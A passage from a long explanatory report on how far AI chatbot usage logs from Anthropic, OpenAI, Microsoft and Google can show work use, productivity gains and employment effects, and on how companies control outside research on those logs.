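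In the two Claude rows, the second figure is half the first, probably mainly because Anthropic changed its definition. In February, it matched each conversation to an occupational task, but in the spring it classified what each conversation produced. Someone who asks why a program keeps crashing is doing a programmer's task but may get an explanation and no code. The periods and products also differ slightly.

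Different definitions of programming can't explain the gap between Claude and ChatGPT, however, because even the narrower Claude figure is four times ChatGPT's programming share. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations, but programmers clearly make up a much larger proportion of Claude's users.

Microsoft 365 Copilot use is closer to ChatGPT use than the table suggests. Counts and colleagues matched their categories to OpenAI's by hand and compared Copilot only with work messages on ChatGPT. Technical help then made up 14% of Copilot use and 10% of work messages on ChatGPT. Decisions made in the matching, such as counting the analysis of an Excel sheet as technical help, could explain a gap that small. The researchers also found that people use Copilot more for finding information, and this difference is almost certainly real.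 About a third of those requests concern the user's own company, whose files and emails Copilot can search.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) applied the same categories to conversations from Bing Copilot, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, and to the donated chats in WildChat, which removes much of the uncertainty about definitions. Among the least active users, programming made up 5.1% of conversations on Bing Copilot and 14.5% on WildChat. Among the most active, it made up 8.9% and 13.1%. The gap between the products was less than half as large among the most active users, which suggests that some of the apparent difference between products comes from how heavily people use them.

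Automation is harder to compare because the published figures measure different things. Axios' *Google: AI adoption at work is broad, but automation remains limited* (2026) reported that less than 10% of Gemini interactions seemed to aim at automating non-routine cognitive work, and noted that Anthropic had reported more automation. Anthropic's first index put automation at 43% of the conversations it classified. But Anthropic's label covers any request that the user hands over with little input, such as "translate this document", whether or not the work is routine. Both figures could therefore be right for the same set of conversations.

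A product's name may not show what kind of use the logs record, because different products can share it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied the consumer version of Copilot, and on phones "Work and Career" never appeared among a month's ten most common combinations of topic and purpose. Counts and colleagues studied a different product with Copilot in its name, where nearly all use is for work.

### When conversations move between products

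A trend within every product can be the reverse of the trend in AI use as a whole. Suppose two products account for all conversations. Product A has 80% of them, and 30% of its conversations are for work. Product B has the other 20%, and 60% of its conversations are for work. A year later, the work share of each product has fallen by two percentage points, but B has grown to 40% of all conversations. The overall work share has therefore risen from 36% to 40%.

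| | A: share of conversations | A: work share | B: share of conversations | B: work share | Overall work share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 36% |
| After | 60% | 28% | 40% | 58% | 40% |

The declines within each product lower the overall work share by two points. But 20% of all conversations have moved to a product whose work share is 30 points higher, which adds six points. So the overall share rises by four points, even though both companies would truthfully report a decline.

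Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the share of messages on personal ChatGPT plans that were for work fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. Axios also noted that people who used personal accounts for work had often persuaded their employers to buy enterprise accounts, and suggested that a shift toward personal use could cut off this source of customers. But the share may be falling because people are still moving their work to enterprise accounts, which would take those messages out of the data.

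Suppose people send 400 work messages and 600 non-work messages from personal accounts. Their employers then buy enterprise accounts, and half the work messages move there. The share of personal-account messages that are about work falls from 40% to 25%, although nobody has changed what they use ChatGPT for.

Moves to enterprise accounts are unlikely to fully explain the fall in the work share of messages on personal plans. Between June 2024 and July 2025, work messages on these plans more than tripled, while non-work messages grew about eightfold, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. That growth in non-work use would have lowered the work share even if no employer had bought enterprise accounts.

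Anthropic has better evidence of this kind of movement because it publishes figures for both its chat product and its API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. Anthropic interprets this as coding moving from Claude.ai to the API. Without the API figures, it would have looked as if programmers were losing interest. Counts and colleagues suspect that programming fell on Microsoft 365 Copilot because users moved to GitHub Copilot and other tools built into programming software, but they say this needs confirmation.

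### Adjusting for population

The simplest correction is to divide usage by population. OpenAI ranks countries and US states by messages per resident, and the first version of Signals used 2023 population estimates from the World Bank and the Census Bureau. Anthropic divides Claude use by the working-age population.

Using a per-person average stops California from ranking first merely because it is large. Treating the result as a ranking of AI use in general assumes that about the same proportion of use is missing in every state. If employers in one state buy more enterprise accounts than employers in another, more of that state's work messages will be missing from Signals, and the state will appear to be falling behind. The average also does not show how many people use the product, since a few heavy users can raise it.

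Reweighting goes further by correcting the mix of people. The analyst divides the data into groups, such as men and women or occupations, calculates the mean for each group, and combines the means according to census totals:

adjusted mean = Σ (group's share of the population) × (mean of y among observed members of the group)

In Anthropic's survey, after controlling for occupation, the share of sessions in which users handed tasks over was 7.3 points lower for women than for men. Raising women from 12% to 50% of the sample would lower the average share by roughly 2.8 points (0.38 × 7.3). This correction is too large to ignore in a study that reports differences of a few points.

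Reweighting works if the people in the data resemble the missing people in the same group. In the formula for selection bias, this means the covariance must be zero within each group. That is a strong assumption, because a woman who uses Claude several times a week and answers a survey about it may have little in common with a woman of the same age and occupation who has never opened it. Reweighting also cannot correct for a group that is entirely absent from the data, such as roofers if the logs contain none.

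Most logs also lack the demographic details needed to weight users to match a census. OpenAI does not ask users for their gender, so it infers gender from first names and keeps only names that belong to one gender more than 95% of the time. An analyst who weighted these users would have to assume that people with rarer or more ambiguous names behave the same way as the users who remain.

### Microsoft's estimate of how many people use AI

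Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, worked through an adjustment of this kind for 147 economies. Their data come from Windows computers that send Microsoft diagnostic information, including visits to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. This avoids dependence on any one chatbot company, although Microsoft sells an AI product of its own. They start with this formula:

share of people using AI = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a computer) × (factor for mobile use)

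The calculation has several steps, each with its own assumption.

1. Misra and colleagues drop people with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, because they would pull the estimate down. This assumes that these people mostly use AI somewhere else. Some of them probably just don't use computers or AI much.

2. Where unusually few people agree to share data, the researchers blend the country's figure with the world average. Suppose the raw figure is 40%, the world average is 20%, and the country's opt-in rate is a quarter of the average rate. The adjusted figure is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25%, so it depends more on the rest of the world than on the country itself. This affects parts of Europe in particular.

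3. They convert the number of computers per working-age person into a scale on which the country with the fewest gets 10% and a country at the 90th percentile gets 100%. The formula treats this as the proportion of people with a computer, but it is really a relative score.

4. They estimate mobile use from the ratio of mobile to desktop internet traffic, on the assumption that AI use follows the same ratio.

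5. They subtract people who use AI on both kinds of device, on the assumption that using it on one is unrelated to using it on the other.

The last assumption, independence, could lead to a substantial overestimate of how many people use AI. If 20% of people use AI on a computer and 16% on a phone, independence implies that 3.2% use it on both and 32.8% use it on at least one. If everyone who uses AI on a phone also uses it on a computer, the total is only 20%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the true overlap is probably larger than they assume, but say the resulting overestimate may be slight.

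Estimated adoption was 26.3% of the working-age population in the United States, 25.9% in South Korea, and 15% on average worldwide. These estimates can show that adoption is far higher in rich countries than in poor ones, but they can't support a claim that the United States is ahead of South Korea.

### Pooling companies

Combining data from several companies would avoid relying on a single product. But the companies would have to define work in the same way and disclose their total traffic, and they mostly publish percentages without totals.

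The missing conversation totals can matter more than any error in the labels. The estimated work share is 27% for ChatGPT and 85% for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Setting aside the difference in dates, the pooled work share would be 33% if ChatGPT had 90% of the combined conversations and 44% if it had 70%.

Pooling companies' logs also counts some people more than once. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 76.5% of 408 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories said they used at least one other chatbot more than once a month. Three companies with a million users each could therefore have between one million and three million distinct users in total. This overlap does not affect the pooled share of conversations, but calculating a pooled share of people requires matching accounts across companies. Even then, the result describes AI use as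 a whole only if the companies that did not take part have little traffic or similar users.

### Checking logs against surveys

A survey of the general population has a known denominator, which logs lack. Breeden (2026) notes in *What AI's workplace adoption means for government agencies* that the Census Bureau now has data on how workers use AI in their jobs. An analyst could use a survey to estimate how many people in each industry use AI, and logs to estimate what they do with it. This assumes that people report their use accurately, that those who refuse to answer are similar to those who respond, and that the logged product is typical of the products they use.

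Surveys also differ from one another. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 23% of US workers used AI for work every week in 2024, while Gallup's figure for 2025 was 19%. AI use at work almost certainly did not fall that year, so the difference presumably comes from the questions or the people who answered. A four-point gap between a log and a survey would therefore not show which one was wrong.

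Google compared non-work conversations in the United States from the Gemini app and AI Mode with the American Time Use Survey, which records how people spend their days. According to Search Engine Journal, government services and civic obligations, such as taxes, licences and fines, made up about twenty times as large a share of the conversations as of people's time. People ask for help with things that are confusing, even if they take little time. Shares of conversations are therefore a poor measure of how people spend their time, though they may indicate fairly well what people find difficult.

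Anthropic made a similar comparison for scientists in November 2026, using 207,049 sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions involved data analysis, while researchers spent an estimated 27.6% of their time on it. Sessions and hours are different units, so the gap between 33.7% and 27.6% means little. The gap between the two products matters more, because a study of Claude Code alone would suggest that scientists spend nearly half their time analysing data.

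Linking a survey to the same people's logs avoids some of these difficulties. In Anthropic's June survey, managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks were only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this to managers using Claude for other things, such as writing or analysis. If so, estimating users' occupations from the tasks in Claude's logs would miss most of the managers.

Comparing people inside and outside a dataset can test for selection directly. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* compared survey participants who donated their ChatGPT histories with those who did not. The two groups reported using ChatGPT about equally often, and 63.8% of donors had used it for more than a year, compared with 58.8% of non-donors. This suggests that donors were not very different from non-donors in how often or how long they had used ChatGPT. But everyone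 in the comparison was already an established ChatGPT user, so it can't show how such users differ from everyone else.

### Traffic from agents

A growing part of the traffic comes from agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human input. At OpenAI's enterprise customers, the agent Codex already produces more text than ChatGPT. OpenAI found that coding and operating computer systems or other agents made up nearly 75% of messages in agentic products, while writing was still the most common use of ChatGPT. Leaving out agents therefore changes the apparent mix of uses as well as the total traffic. OpenAI warns that Signals probably underrepresents business and technical uses for this reason.

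The bias is also changing. Between February and the August edition of Enterprise Signals, the number of weekly Codex users at these customers grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. The legal and sales figures must have started from a low base, but if this continues, chat data will miss more and more ordinary office work, and a correction based on programmers will no longer be adequate.

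Including agents creates a different problem. Claude Code splits a job into many smaller API calls, and Anthropic's March report counted each call as a separate task. Suppose a sample contains 100 chats, ten of them about code, and one programming job that an agent completes in 30 calls. Counting the job once gives a coding share of 11%, while counting every call gives 31%. Both figures are valid, but only the first approximates the share of people's requests that were about code.

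LeadDev reported that Google added API traffic to its ATLAS study "in order to adequately capture key work use cases like coding", but Google lists agentic coding among the uses that the study does not reflect. The results may therefore miss much of the coding that people delegate most fully to AI.

Agents could come to account for most of the work recorded in logs. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that, by August 2026, agents that employees used interactively were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. In a log that measured working time, people would account for only a seventh of the total. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so people may never have read much of the recorded output. Anthropic is an extreme case because its staff build these tools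 and have strong reasons to use them, but Wilmers and colleagues think it could be an early indicator for other companies.

Agents make it less clear what population a usage statistic describes. A share of messages describes what people did if a person typed each one, but a log entry may not reflect any human decision if an agent runs on a schedule or takes its instructions from another agent. To keep figures comparable, companies would need to record who or what started each session, group all the calls that belong to one job, and publish the results for people and agents separately.

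## What usage figures can show about jobs and productivity

Usage figures are good evidence of which tasks people bring to a chatbot. They are weaker evidence that AI saves time on those tasks, and weaker still that it changes anyone's job, because both conclusions depend on what happens outside the conversation.

Suppose the logs contain many requests for help with checking invoices, a task that belongs to bookkeepers. Before an official could conclude that AI will change bookkeeping, four assumptions have to hold:

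1. The task was done at work. The user was keeping an employer's books and was not a student with an exercise or a tenant disputing a bill.
2. The output was used. The user did not give up on it or redo the whole thing by hand.
3. Time was saved, even after counting the minutes spent writing the request and checking the answer.
4. The employer responded. If the bookkeeper now finishes by three o'clock, the firm might hire fewer bookkeepers, give this one more to do, or never notice.

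Logs contain some evidence on the first two assumptions. Estimates of the third rely heavily on a model's judgement, and testing the fourth requires employment data.

### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic sorts conversations into five types of interaction. Two count as automation: "directive", in which the user hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth, and "feedback loop", in which the user hands over a task and gives feedback as needed. The other three, which count as augmentation, are learning about a topic, working on a task with Claude, and asking Claude to comment on the user's own work.

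| Claude.ai sample | Automation | Augmentation | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

In August 2025, an increase in directive use made it look as if users were rapidly learning to delegate. Three months later, more than half of that increase had reversed. Anthropic (2026) suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory, had encouraged people to work more collaboratively. But Anthropic had also changed the model that labels the conversations, and it had previously found that different models give modestly different labels. The four-point fall in automation is small enough that the change of model may explain part of it.

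Anthropic classed 77% of its August 2025 sample of API traffic as automation. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* took this to show that companies were embedding Claude into workflows. They probably were, but Anthropic's sampling method also raises the figure. Each record is a single prompt and response, with nothing linking it to earlier exchanges. If a lawyer uses a drafting app built on Claude and revises a clause six times, the sample may contain just one of those requests, which could easily look like a task handed over in a single request. The API figure was still about three quarters in November 2025, but Anthropic (2026) reports that it had fallen sharply by February 2026, so the 77% is also out of date.

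Classifying a conversation as automation or augmentation does not predict its effect on jobs. A request to translate a menu counts as automation, although the person asking would never have paid a translator. When an analyst spends the afternoon revising a forecast with Claude, that counts as augmentation, even if the firm then finds that it needs one analyst instead of two.

The same problem affects a more detailed result from the June 2026 report. Anthropic compared work conversations about the tasks of high-wage and low-wage occupations. In the top third by wage, users took 1.53 times as many turns as in the bottom third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn. Anthropic thinks this looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it, since people stay involved in the most valuable tasks. But each person who stays involved may get more work done, so employers may still need fewer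 people.

The NBER working paper *How People Use ChatGPT* uses different categories and gives a somewhat different picture. It classifies 49% of all messages as asking for information or advice and 40% as asking ChatGPT to do something ("Doing"). Among work messages, "Doing" was the larger category, at 56%. But about two thirds of writing requests were for changes to text the user supplied, such as editing or translation, so a person had often done part of the work already. The paper concludes that much of ChatGPT's economic value comes from helping people make decisions. "Doing" overlaps with "automation" but isn't equivalent to it, so the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable.

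### Whether the task succeeded

In January 2026, Anthropic began publishing how often Claude completes the task it is given. The success rate was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% through the API, in samples of a million records each from November 2025.

Claude judges whether a task succeeded. Researchers compared its judgements on Claude.ai with a human's on a small set of conversations that users had sent in as feedback, and Anthropic describes the measure only as directionally accurate. A user who leaves without another word may be satisfied or disgusted. METR (2026) had a model judge programming sessions by METR staff and found that the model tended to assume success whenever the user quit without complaining. Even when a task does succeed, the user may not use the result.

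Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer. In the API, it dropped from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. On Claude.ai the decline was much slower, perhaps because users break long jobs into steps and correct mistakes along the way. These rates come from tasks that people chose to bring to Claude. If users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, its success rate across all the tasks in an occupation would be lower. A better model might not raise the measured rate, because users might bring it harder tasks.

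Anthropic used the success rates to improve its measure of how much of each job AI could affect. Its simpler measure counts the tasks that have appeared in Claude's logs. By that count, 49% of occupations have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude. The count accumulates over successive reports, so it can't fall. The newer measure, effective AI coverage, weights each task by its success rate and by how much of the working day it takes up. Data entry workers score high on it even though only two of their nine tasks appear in the logs, because one of those two, typing in data from documents, is most of the job.

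Radiologists also move up, because Claude often succeeds at interpreting diagnostic images and reporting on them. But many of those requests could come from patients asking about their own scans, whereas few people do data entry outside work.

In the March 2026 report, experienced users succeeded more often than less experienced users, even within narrow categories such as corporate financial analysis. The experienced users also delegated less to Claude and revised more with it, which fits the idea that they had learned how to get good answers.

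But early adopters may have been better from the first day at explaining what they wanted. A government that wants to fund AI training because of this result would do better to run a trial first, with the training randomly assigned.

### How much time the model thinks people saved

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate, for each of 100,000 conversations, how long a professional would have needed without AI and how long the user took with it. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

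Anthropic first checked whether Claude gave similar estimates when the question was reworded, using 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The estimates correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, so the wording matters little, but the estimates could still be consistently wrong.

The more useful test compared Claude's estimates with the time developers had recorded on 1,000 software tasks. The rank correlation was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers' own estimates made beforehand. Claude came close despite seeing only a title and a short description of each task, while the developers knew the code. When Anthropic compared the logarithms of the times, which takes account of how far apart they are and not just their order, the gap was wider, at 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers.

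Neither correlation shows whether the average estimate is right. A model that doubled all its estimates would rank the tasks just as well. Suppose a model estimates that a task would have taken 60 minutes without AI, and the user finished it in 12. The estimated saving is 80%, but if the task would really have taken 30 minutes, the saving was 60%. In the test, Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and tended to overestimate overall. The test also covered only estimates of the time without AI, and only for software tasks, because nobody had recorded such times for other work, such as a lawyer's work on a contract.

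METR's exercise is a good check on the method because its researcher could question the users, who were seven of METR's own technical staff. It covered 5,305 of their Claude Code transcripts from January 2026, so it needed no access to a company's logs. A model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. Dividing that estimate by the time the staff spent gave time-savings factors of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

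METR had only 34 human estimates to check its model against. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of these and usually too high. Their correlation with the human estimates, 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, is not comparable with Claude's much lower 0.46 in the software test. METR's model was given the session and the code it produced, and it was checked against people's guesses about how long the work would have taken, not recorded time. When several staff members estimated their own speedup for a few days, all of their answers were lower than the model's.

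METR treats its factors as a soft upper bound on productivity, mainly because people do different work when they have AI. In a sample of eight pieces of work by one staff member, three and a half would not have happened without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time. A tool that nobody would otherwise have built may be worth something, but building it with AI doesn't save the hours it would have taken without AI. People also use Claude Code for only part of the day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and spends the other four in meetings is at most 2.5 times as productive over the day.

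Randomised trials have generally found smaller time savings than Claude's estimate of 80%. Anthropic lists results of 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and one below zero. Some of the gap arises because the trials used older models, and some because the logs omit work such as polishing the output after the chat. People can also misjudge how AI affects their speed. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. In Anthropic's June survey, 86% of respondents reported that AI had increased their speed, which is better evidence of how they perceived their speed than of how fast they worked.

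Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a newer trial with a mix of tasks closer to ordinary office research. Economists recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them free access to Claude Code for two months. After six months, the researchers given access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

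| Used AI for | Given Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still produce some. Many in the control group also used AI, so the trial measured the effect of free access rather than of AI itself. Even so, it shows how usage data can mislead. The same team followed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents and found that they had produced more research than non-adopters. Productive researchers may simply adopt new tools sooner, but anyone who had only that comparison would probably have credited the agents.

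### From minutes to economic growth

Anthropic turned its time savings into an estimate for the whole US economy with Hulten's theorem, a standard result for adding up efficiency gains in small parts of an economy. Spread over ten years, the formula is roughly:

annual productivity gain = (1/10) × Σ (occupation's share of all wages) × (task's share of its working time) × ln(time without AI / time with AI)

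Cutting the time a task takes by 80% makes it five times as fast, and ln(5) is about 1.61. If programmers earned 1% of all wages and spent 23% of their time writing code, speeding up that task would raise the economy's productivity by a total of 0.01 × 0.23 × 1.61, or 0.37%, which is about 0.04 percentage points a year. Tasks that don't appear in the logs add nothing to the estimate. The sum over all tasks was 1.8 percentage points a year, which would roughly double recent US productivity growth.

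This estimate assumes that everyone adopts AI within ten years for every task in the sample, that models never improve, and that time saved becomes output. Claude also supplied the share of working time that each task takes. Anthropic calls the result an exercise, not a prediction, and the assumption that models never improve biases the estimate downward.

The time saving has a large effect on the answer. If every covered task had the same 80% saving, tasks worth about 11% of all wages would be enough to produce 1.8 points. Keeping that 11% fixed and substituting the savings found in trials gives:

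| Time saved on covered tasks | Added productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.8 points |
| 56% | 0.9 points |
| 40% | 0.6 points |
| 26% | 0.3 points |
| 14% | 0.2 points |

The trials covered particular jobs and earlier models, so none of the lower rows is a better forecast for 2030 than the top row. But the largest figure is nine times the smallest, and the top row depends on Claude's estimates of how long people would have taken.

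In January 2026, Anthropic adjusted the figure for failures by multiplying each task's saving by its success rate, which lowered the estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. The correction is sensible but probably too small. If a one-hour task takes 12 minutes with AI and succeeds 67% of the time, Anthropic's method gives an average saving of 0.67 × 48, or about 32 minutes. But each failed attempt also wastes 12 minutes, which lowers the average to 28. If the user also has to spend ten minutes checking every answer, because they can't know in advance which ones are wrong, the average falls to 18 minutes. That is 30% of the hour, compared with 80% when the attempt succeeds and needs no checking.

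Another adjustment allows for tasks that depend on each other. Suppose a teacher spends half the day preparing lessons and half giving them. If preparation becomes five times as fast, Anthropic's basic formula makes the teacher 2.2 times as productive. But if preparation and teaching must stay in fixed proportion, the gain is at most a factor of 1.7. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another, and the basic formula corresponds to an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, where slow tasks limit the gains from faster ones, Anthropic's estimate fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. Allowing for failures as well brought it to 0.8 for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API.

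Nobody knows the right elasticity for most occupations, and usage data can't reveal it. A legislator who quotes the 1.8 figure is using the estimate without either correction.

### Frequent tasks and important ones

Even a perfect count of tasks would not show how much each one matters. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), the November study of 207,049 research sessions, compares how often each activity appears with how much research time it takes.

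| Activity | Estimated share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, most of them active AI users in the life and health sciences, about which activities matter most to their results. EconoTimes reported that they ranked ideas first and gathering data second. These two activities accounted for under 16% of Claude sessions. A funding agency that ranked activities by usage would conclude that AI was transforming science, even though most of the usage it measured was help with drafts and data.

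The time shares cover only research. They leave out teaching, reviewing and other duties, which take up an estimated 63.4% of researchers' time, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박정환, 2026). Data analysis is therefore about 10% of a researcher's working week. The estimates come from SciNet, a database of 7,262 research tasks that its creators built with a language model and checked against published papers and laboratory protocols.

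Labels for individual tasks are also fairly unreliable. The classifier assigned the right task to 69% of 5,000 artificial transcripts, and to 64% of those left after the researchers removed transcripts containing the label's wording. It was more accurate on the 34 broad fields, at 83%. The main comparisons use groups of tasks, and using only the classifier's highest-confidence labels changed the correlations very little.

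AI can be important for developing ideas even if it is seldom used for that purpose. Scientists may have ideas during sessions classified as analysis, and a two-minute exchange that changes the direction of a project counts the same as a two-minute fix to a chart. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. OpenAI reported that 68% of scientists had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas.

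This can be true alongside Anthropic's 4.2%. Suppose 100 scientists have 50 sessions each, and 68 of them each use three sessions to discuss ideas. Then 68% of the scientists have used the chatbot for ideas, but only 204 of the 5,000 sessions, or 4.1%, were spent on that. Neither figure measures the quality of the ideas.

More output at one stage of work can also create a queue at the next. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a sample of 15 million Gemini interactions with a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of demand for checking AI's output.

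Anthropic's researchers used an economic model to estimate how far AI could speed up research. In statistics and computer science, they estimated that current AI capabilities would about double output, and that automating every non-physical step would increase it up to 15 or 16 times. They present these figures as scenarios. A language model produced both the task database and the ratings of what AI can do, so the results are more useful for comparing fields than for planning a research budget.

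### Linking usage to employment

To learn whether employers respond, researchers also need data on jobs, because usage figures alone can support opposite predictions, as Anthropic's January report shows. Removing the tasks that Claude performs would leave travel agents with simpler work, such as issuing tickets and collecting payments, and property managers with harder work, such as negotiating contracts. Most people would guess that travel agents would lose jobs. David Autor and Neil Thompson's economic framework might instead predict more jobs at lower pay for travel agents, because more people could do the remaining work, and fewer jobs at higher pay for property managers.

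The best-known attempt to link the two kinds of data is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published in August 2025. It uses monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare occupations with more and less exposure to AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed since late 2022, after controlling for firm-wide changes. Older workers in the same occupations did not show this decline.

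"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" also used the Anthropic Economic Index to divide occupations by how people use Claude for their tasks. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where automation was common, but not in those where augmentation was. Anthropic cites the study as early evidence that the distinction is useful. The finding is the strongest reason to take the labels seriously, because labels that were mostly noise would be unlikely to separate occupations that lost young workers from those that didn't.

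This falls short of proof that automation removed the jobs, for three main reasons. First, technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The controls for each firm account for a general hiring freeze, but not for a decision to stop hiring junior programmers in particular. Second, the Index describes conversations from around the start of 2025, more than two years after the decline began. Third, the link is at the level of occupations, so the study cannot show that the firms that cut young staff were the ones using AI.

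In October 2025, Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings found no discernible disruption in the US labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than during earlier waves of technology, and the share of workers in jobs exposed to AI was steady. This conflicts with the Stanford result less than it seems to, because workers aged 22 to 25 in a few occupations are a small part of the labour force, and a sharp fall in their employment would barely change the national mix of occupations.

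In March 2026, Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared observed exposure, the measure based on Claude's logs, with a US government household survey. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations was about 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. Both findings can be true because young people who aren't hired into exposed occupations may stay at university or take other jobs, in which case they would not add to unemployment in those occupations.

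In a Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to the same people's employment records. They could therefore compare individuals who used AI with those who did not, which nobody can do with published log statistics. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Their records end in 2024, before coding agents were common, and a comparison of employed workers would not show effects on people whom firms never hired.

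Based on these studies, it is fairly likely that hiring of young people has slowed in some jobs exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible contributor. The studies do not support claims of widespread job losses up to early 2026. However, agents have become much more capable since most of this data was collected, so the lack of a broad effect then offers only limited reassurance about the effect now.

Workers' expectations are more mixed. In the June survey, 10% of respondents thought they would probably lose their job within a year, but over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60%. Respondents who handed over the most tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and their prospects of finding work. Their optimism may be justified, or people who are already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more to it. The survey did not cover their employers, who will make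 the decisions about jobs and pay.

### Figures in official documents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote for a group of governments, cites a figure of at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems to show that AI has spread quickly. The figure supports that claim well. OpenAI reported about that many weekly users for ChatGPT alone in 2025, and although some people have more than one account, users of other chatbots make up for the double counting. The figure would be poor support for a claim about work, because it includes people who only ask for one recipe a week.

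Staff of the Democratic minority on the US Senate's labour committee, working for Senator Bernie Sanders, claimed in October 2025 that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. They based the figure on ChatGPT's judgments, made from federal job descriptions, of how much of each occupation AI could replace. The figure is therefore an estimate of exposure and includes no data on people using AI for these tasks. The staff had no evidence that the output would be good enough, that it would save time, or that employers would respond by cutting staff. Conversation logs could have provided evidence about the quality of the output by showing where people had tried AI and how often it seemed to work, but they would not have produced a figure for lost jobs either.

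## How companies control outside research on their data

Unless users donate their own chats, outsiders can study chatbot conversation logs only through programmes that the companies run, on terms that the companies set. Senator Sanders's staff, for example, could not have studied ChatGPT's logs. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched programmes for outside researchers in 2026. Anthropic let its partners publish whatever they found, but gave them only aggregated results from samples it had drawn. OpenAI offers money and possibly more detailed data, but keeps more control over what researchers publish.

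### Seven points of control

A company can influence a study without falsifying a number or asking anyone to lie. It can do so through its choices about:

- Partners. The company can pick researchers who already like its products or who depend on it for access.
- Questions. It can approve a study of time saved at work and turn down one about bad medical advice.
- The sample. If it leaves out employers' accounts, for example, much of the use that matters for jobs disappears.
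- The tool. Researchers who have to use the company's software can ask only what the software can answer.
- Money. People who hope for a second grant have a reason not to annoy whoever paid the first.
- Redactions. The company can remove results before the public sees them, or before the researchers do.
- Publication. It can delay a paper, ask for softer wording or block it.

A company that blocks a finished paper may face a scandal if the researchers complain. It is much harder to notice when a company rejects a study at the proposal stage, because there are no findings to suppress.

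### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

In February 2026, Anthropic began working with the Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic chose them for expertise that its own team lacked. It also had existing relationships with them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a first attempt. This is a sensible way to test something new, but it gave critics with no ties to the company little chance of taking part.

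Each group wrote its own research questions. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped turn them into facets the software could handle, and the company checked the proposals for legal risk. Anthropic denies steering the questions toward answers that would make it look good.

The groups then tested their questions on WildChat and had one last chance to revise them. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could not do this on Claude's traffic because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review for every new set of results. This put the groups at a disadvantage, since they had to settle their questions before seeing any results from Claude users.

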